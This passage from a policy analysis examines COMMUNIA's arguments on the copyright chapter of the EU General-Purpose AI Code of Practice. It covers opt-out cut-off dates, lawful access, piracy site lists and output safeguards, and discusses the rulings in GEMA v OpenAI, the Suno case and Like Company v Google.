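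This approach requires a cut-off date, so COMMUNIA proposed that developers record when training starts. Opt-outs made after that date do not affect that model. Suppose a developer crawls the web in January 2027, starts training on 1 March and releases the model on 1 October. If an illustrator opts out on 10 February, the developer must try to remove all copies of the drawings, including those it found on other people's websites. If the illustrator opts out on 15 April, the developer can finish and sell the model but must keep the drawings out of the next one.

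Under the September 2024 proposal, developers would announce the cut-off date when they released the model, so the illustrator would learn only in October that the April opt-out had come too late. COMMUNIA's later request that developers "clearly communicate deadlines for training models" would help more if they announced the deadlines in advance.

The final chapter contains no cut-off date and no express duty to remove works already collected. Measure 1.3 mainly concerns crawling, so the illustrator who opted out in February probably could not use it to demand that a company remove drawings copied in January. Copyright law might still help if training involves further copying. The compulsory training-data summary gives the period in which a company collected scraped data, so rightsholders can compare this with the date of their opt-out.

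COMMUNIA said its view of trained models assumes that a model stores no copies of the works and that all copying relevant to copyright ends with training. If a model contains copies, distributing it may reproduce the works again, and the argument for leaving the model alone is much weaker. Szpunar treated the trained model as a separate step in analysing reproduction, and national courts have begun to rule on memorisation.

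### Objections to the opt-out system

Some rightsholders reject the opt-out system altogether because they think companies should ask first. An opt-out puts the work on authors, who must learn about the signals and apply them, and does little for material that went online before the signals existed. The question reached the European Parliament through a report by Axel Voss, a member of its Legal Affairs Committee. His first draft placed generative AI training outside the existing copyright framework, including the TDM exceptions. Nobre and Nielbock wrote the first response on COMMUNIA's blog, *A first look into the JURI draft report on copyright and AI*, which described the draft as a response to legal uncertainty and perceived unfairness.

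In *INI on copyright and generative AI: Final assessment and recommendation* (2026), COMMUNIA still called for the amended report to be rejected, partly because the text required an itemised list of every protected work used in training. COMMUNIA supported transparency that would make opt-outs work but considered such a list practically impossible for large models.

The committee adopted the report on 28 January 2026. In *INI on copyright and generative AI: After the vote* (2026), COMMUNIA welcomed amendments recognising that the TDM exceptions cover AI training, but objected to a call for press and news media to have "full control" over AI uses of their content. That passage referred to "explicit consent", which could replace the opt-out with a requirement to ask permission first. COMMUNIA had argued before the vote that nothing justified placing the press above other rightsholders. However,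 in the case before the Court of Justice, as Szpunar explains, press publishers argue that chatbots' summaries can replace their articles and threaten their revenue.

Parliament adopted the text on 10 March by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*. The resolution has no immediate legal effect. COMMUNIA called the outcome "disappointing" and the report incoherent in *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026).

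Others think that opt-outs already restrict training too much. In *The Battle for Data*, a Meta-funded policy brief, Biga (2026) calls the EU system balanced but argues that it gives up some of the economic growth an unrestricted exception could bring. Biga adds that copyright would still apply to a model's output, so controlling training is not necessarily the best way to protect creators. That protection would not help an illustrator whose clients switch to AI images that don't resemble the illustrator's drawings. Biga does agree with COMMUNIA that opt-outs need to be standardised and machine-readable.

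COMMUNIA's view that Article 4 covers training gained support in November 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar thinks the exception generally applies to training, subject to limits such as lawful access to the works. If the Court agrees, opting out will remain the main way for rightsholders to keep lawfully accessible work out of commercial training.

In July the Commission left the meaning of Article 4(3) to the judges and expected the pending case to clarify Article 4. The Court may instead follow Szpunar's advice and leave the training questions unanswered. One of his reasons was the lack of evidence that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). The Commission is meanwhile preparing a review of the Copyright Directive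 that will examine the TDM exceptions. Its new consultation on copyright, which covered the use of protected works in AI among other issues, closed on 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

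## Measures that COMMUNIA said went beyond existing law

COMMUNIA argued that some measures in the drafts exceeded Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act, which requires providers to have a copyright policy, and that others reinterpreted copyright law, which is a task for the Court of Justice. The drafters can fix a measure that misstates copyright law by rewording it, but a measure outside Article 53(1)(c) has to be removed.

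COMMUNIA used the interpretation argument mainly against the rule on lawful access, and the scope argument against the measures on a model's output in the first two drafts.

### Lawful access

The TDM exception covers only works that are "lawfully accessible". The second draft asked signatories to make "reasonable and proportionate efforts to ensure that they have lawful access".

In its January 2025 submission, COMMUNIA said that a developer can arguably meet the Copyright Directive's condition simply by not using illegal means to access a work. It considered the draft code stricter on this point because the draft would have added a duty to check beforehand, which would raise costs and narrow the exception.

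Rightsholders thought the same words weakened the law. Kroet reported in *Generative AI code contradicts copyright law, industry says* that 15 rightsholder organisations, including News Media Europe and the Federation of European Publishers, wrote to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen in early 2025. They complained that under the draft companies would only have to make an effort, when the law requires them to have lawful access.

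The two sides disagreed about what "lawful access" means in the Directive. Suppose a blog republishes a newspaper article without permission, and a crawler copies it from there. If lawful access means only that the crawler did not bypass any barrier, the article is lawfully accessible, and the draft's duty to check adds a burden that the Directive does not impose. If it means that the copy must be online lawfully, the exception does not apply. Under that reading, a company that checked the blog and wrongly concluded that the copy was lawful would have kept its commitment under the Code but still infringed copyright. No EU court had ruled on which reading was correct, and COMMUNIA argued that only the Court of Justice could decide.

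In the third draft, Peukert and Castets-Renard replaced the efforts standard with a promise not to circumvent "effective technological measures", a term from the EU's 2001 copyright directive. The final version lists paywalls and subscription models among the barriers that signatories must respect. COMMUNIA welcomed the change. The new promise is close to COMMUNIA's reading of the Directive, but it does not define lawful access, so the courts could still adopt a stricter reading.

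At least one court has since treated circumvention as decisive. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the Munich Regional Court found that Suno, a US company whose software generates music, lacked lawful access to songs because it had scraped them from YouTube by getting around download restrictions. The case of the article on the blog remains harder to decide.

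### Piracy websites

The first draft encouraged signatories not to crawl websites on the Commission's Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List. In its November 2024 submission, COMMUNIA objected that the list is a staff working document with no legal effect, not an official statement by the Commissioners. Stakeholders report the sites, and no procedure exists to confirm the alleged piracy. Commission staff try to keep the information accurate but do not necessarily rely on court decisions. The list is meant to encourage operators to deal with infringing goods and content themselves. COMMUNIA strongly advised against turning it into an exclusion list for crawlers.

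The drafters removed the reference from the second draft. That version targeted sites "widely known" for offering infringing content on a commercial scale and having "no substantial legitimate uses", and it encouraged signatories only to take public authorities' lists into account. COMMUNIA supported all these changes.

Under the final test, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories must exclude websites that courts or public authorities in the EU or the European Economic Area recognise as "persistently and repeatedly infringing" copyright on a commercial scale. An EU website will link to the official lists. The Commission is a public authority, but it takes no position on the entries in its Watch List, so the list can hardly count as recognition.

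This test gives companies certainty but somewhat disadvantages rightsholders, because a new piracy site, or a copy of a blocked site at a new address, falls outside the commitment until a court or authority acts. However, the public list will show rightsholders which sites every signatory has promised to avoid, which is some of the information COMMUNIA wanted companies to publish.

### Four attempts at a rule on outputs

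A model's output can infringe copyright even if its training was lawful. Each version of the Code dealt with this risk differently.

| Version | What signatories would do | COMMUNIA's response |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Take reasonable measures against infringing output from products built on the model | Asked for deletion |
| Second draft | Make best efforts to prevent "overfitting"; prohibit infringing uses in their terms | Asked for deletion of both |
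| Third draft | Make reasonable efforts against memorisation that leads to repeated infringing output; prohibit infringing uses, except for open-source models | Welcomed the changes |
| Final version | Use technical safeguards against infringing reproduction of training content; prohibit infringing uses, or warn users of open-source models | Described the measure without repeating its call for deletion |

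The first draft of the Code encouraged signatories, except small and medium-sized ones, to supply a model only to customers that promised to prevent repeated output "identical or recognisably similar to protected works". COMMUNIA's *Our analysis of the 1st draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* replied that the AI Act requires only model providers, not companies that build products on their models, to have a copyright policy.

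The second draft targeted overfitting, which means that a model follows its training data too closely and handles new material badly. De Cock, a lobbyist who works for technology companies and non-profits, pointed out in *From Upload to Output Filters?* (2025) that overfitting can be deliberate, for instance when a company wants a model to reproduce its own technical documents. COMMUNIA reported that participants in the January working group meeting made a similar point.

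COMMUNIA welcomed the narrower focus on memorisation, although in January it had argued that measures on output had no place in the Code. But according to COMMUNIA, the chair told the last plenary that he and his colleagues were reconsidering the measure because memorisation is a technical term with no legal definition.

The final Measure 1.4 commits signatories to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent their models from reproducing training content "in an infringing manner". Under the third draft, companies had to try to stop their models from memorising that content. The final text covers what a model produces instead, so a company can arguably leave a memorised song in the model and block it before it reaches the user.

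### When a similar output infringes

COMMUNIA objected that the early drafts treated similar output as if it were always infringing output. It argued that a similar output infringes only if it meets all of these conditions:

- it involves something that copyright covers, which an artist's style, for example, is not;
- it is not an independent creation that happens to resemble the work;
- no exception applies, such as those for quotation, caricature, parody and pastiche.

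Suppose a user asks a chatbot to turn a famous love song into a complaint about a late train, and posts the result online. The new lyrics keep several of the original lines, so they copy more than style, and copyright covers posting them. The user named the song, so the resemblance is not a coincidence. Whether the post infringes therefore depends on the exceptions to copyright. In *Deckmyn* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a parody must evoke an existing work, differ noticeably from it, and express humour or mockery. A court must also strike a fair balance between the songwriter's interests and the user's freedom of expression. The train song probably meets these requirements and so does not infringe. If the user had asked for the original lyrics and posted those, it is not obvious that any exception would apply.

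A filter for recognisable similarity would block both texts. A parody works only if audiences recognise the original, so the phrase "recognisably similar" in the first two drafts covers almost any successful parody.

COMMUNIA extended the argument about users' rights by claiming that a close copy made for private consumption infringes no exclusive right until the user shares it. De Cock, more cautiously, allowed that such a copy might be a "private infringing reproduction". EU copyright law also covers private copying, and the exception for it is optional for member states and subject to conditions. COMMUNIA's claim also depends on the user making the copy, rather than the company that runs the model.

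### Output filters and open-source models

COMMUNIA distinguished safeguards inside a model from filters in the product people use. Filters act on a user's request, so they can block a quotation or parody that the user has a right to make. COMMUNIA thought the first draft would effectively have required such filters, and that a code of practice could not introduce this risk to fundamental rights without legislation.

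De Cock compared output filters with the upload filters used by content-sharing platforms, where Article 17(7) of the Copyright Directive requires lawful uploads to remain available. De Cock thought output filters were harder to justify, because a chatbot normally shows its answer to one person, and existing rules already apply if that person publishes it. De Cock feared that even the second draft's overfitting measure could lead to filters, but COMMUNIA considered that measure less risky for users because it concerned how companies build their models.

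The final text gives lawful outputs some protection. Signatories promise to prevent only infringing reproduction, so they do not have to block the train song. But Measure 1.4 has no equivalent of Article 17(7), and a company that blocks lawful parodies to be safe does not breach the measure.

The second draft's ban on infringing uses would have been hard for open-source providers to enforce, because anyone may download their models and the projects often lack a stable group of maintainers who could supervise later use. The ban would also have conflicted with open-source licences, which cannot restrict what people do with the software. The third draft exempted open-source providers from the ban. The final version only requires them to alert users, in the model's documentation, that infringing uses are prohibited.

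They must still provide technical safeguards. Someone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filters, so safeguards built in during training are the most likely to last. One example is removing duplicate texts that the model might otherwise memorise.

### The case for output measures

COMMUNIA said that Article 53(1)(c) concerns infringement only at the input stage, when developers collect and copy works. This is hard to accept, because the provision uses the words "in particular" to present opt-outs as one part of complying with EU copyright law.

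The European Copyright Society's *Copyright and Generative AI* (2025), an opinion by a group of copyright scholars, explains that outputs need separate treatment because the TDM exceptions may cover training but not the generation of output. A company could therefore respect every opt-out and still infringe copyright through its model's outputs, so a compliance policy that ignored outputs would be incomplete.

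COMMUNIA's argument about scope is stronger against the first draft, which would have used contracts to impose duties on companies that don't have them under the AI Act. The final measure mostly concerns the provider's own model. Customers must accept a ban on infringing uses, but copyright law already applies to those customers.

The scholars also described "significant legal uncertainty" about memorisation. Courts began to address it the same year.

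### GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, which manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI in Munich over nine song lyrics. The Munich Regional Court ruled largely in its favour on 11 November 2025. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics for training. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, very simple prompts, such as a question about a named song's lyrics, were enough to retrieve them. The court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex. It concluded that the models themselves contained copies, and it did not require GEMA to identify the specific data that stored them.

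OpenAI argued that users were responsible for the output and that exceptions, including the one for TDM, covered any copying. The court rejected this defence, as the law firm MME (2026) explains. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the judges thought the TDM exception so clearly did not apply that they saw no need to consult the Court of Justice.

The ruling fits COMMUNIA's three conditions, because the output was protected text, its source was the original, and no exception applied. But it undermines COMMUNIA's assumption that trained models store no copies, and its treatment of infringing output as mainly something users do. It is also unclear how far a company can rely on a user's wish to write a parody if the company makes the copy.

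The judgment was not final. OpenAI told Euronews Next that it disagreed with the ruling and that it covered only a limited set of lyrics. The Observatory thought an appeal very likely, but no appeal ruling appears to have followed. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, an early commentary, found the reasoning partly helpful and partly unconvincing.

The same court ruled for GEMA again in the Suno case, and Rath (2026) reported in *Klage der Gema* at the end of July that Suno must pay damages. According to The Freelance, the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which stores an image or recording imperfectly but still contains it. It also held that offering the model to the public infringed copyright. If other courts apply that reasoning to downloadable models, a warning in the documentation will not protect open-source developers. In *Getty Images v Stability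 AI*, an English court had reached the opposite conclusion about whether a model contains copies.

### Like Company v Google

The case before the Court of Justice concerns press publishers' separate right over online uses of their publications, and the publisher, Like Company, does not claim copyright in its articles. One article reported a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton in Hungary. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that a user asked Google's Gemini chatbot for a summary, and the answer included the dimensions of a pool that the article never mentioned.

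Advocate General Szpunar advised that chatbots may repeat the facts in an article. An answer can infringe if it reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original, or if the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the provider is liable if such uses are inherent in its business model or if it lacks credible and effective countermeasures. Rijo reports that the dolphin summary does not appear to meet the test for infringement.

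Szpunar's advice partly supports both sides. His point about countermeasures supports the idea behind Measure 1.4, because safeguards could affect whether a company is liable. His test for infringing answers supports COMMUNIA's view that similarity alone is not enough for infringement. A parody of an article, for instance, would rarely make the article unnecessary.

The case also shows a gap in the Code. Gemini retrieves web pages while answering, but the safeguards in Measure 1.4 apply to training content, so an answer that copies a newly retrieved article seems to fall outside them unless the article was also in the training data. Changing how the model was trained would do little to prevent such copying. The company would probably need controls in the chatbot itself, where COMMUNIA saw the greatest risk to users.

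The opinion does not bind the judges, who are now deliberating. It also leaves open whether the Munich court's view of memorisation is correct, because Szpunar addressed the trained model among the hypothetical questions, and he said his views on those would sometimes be provisional.

### Was COMMUNIA consistent?

COMMUNIA opposed interpreting copyright law through the Code, yet it wanted the Code to define the effect of an opt-out. Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive does not say whether a developer must delete a copy that it made lawfully before the opt-out, and the European Copyright Society said the timing of opt-outs needed clarification. COMMUNIA's proposal would have filled that gap by having developers remove opted-out works from their datasets but leave trained models unchanged. In its November 2024 submission, COMMUNIA described both parts as "clear". The proposal looks much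 like the kind of interpretation that COMMUNIA objected to in the measure on lawful access.

Its best reply is that Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to "identify and comply with" opt-outs. To write a policy for this, a company must decide what compliance involves, and rightsholders need some disclosure to check the result. Both additions would therefore help apply the AI Act, whereas the provision does not mention lawful access or output. A promise to delete works would also leave the courts free to decide that the Directive requires more or less than deletion.

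This reply is convincing on disclosure, which doesn't change copyright law. It is less convincing on the effect of an opt-out, because much of it would also justify the lawful access measure. A promise to try to check that access is lawful would leave the courts just as free to decide, and lawful access is a condition of the same exception.

COMMUNIA's policy aims explain the difference better. It feared that interpreting the law through a code would expand exclusive rights and weaken the TDM exception. Writing about the third draft, it also argued that the EU's approach to AI training relies on creators being able to use and enforce their opt-outs. The drafters could have agreed with both points without accepting COMMUNIA's view of what a code may contain.
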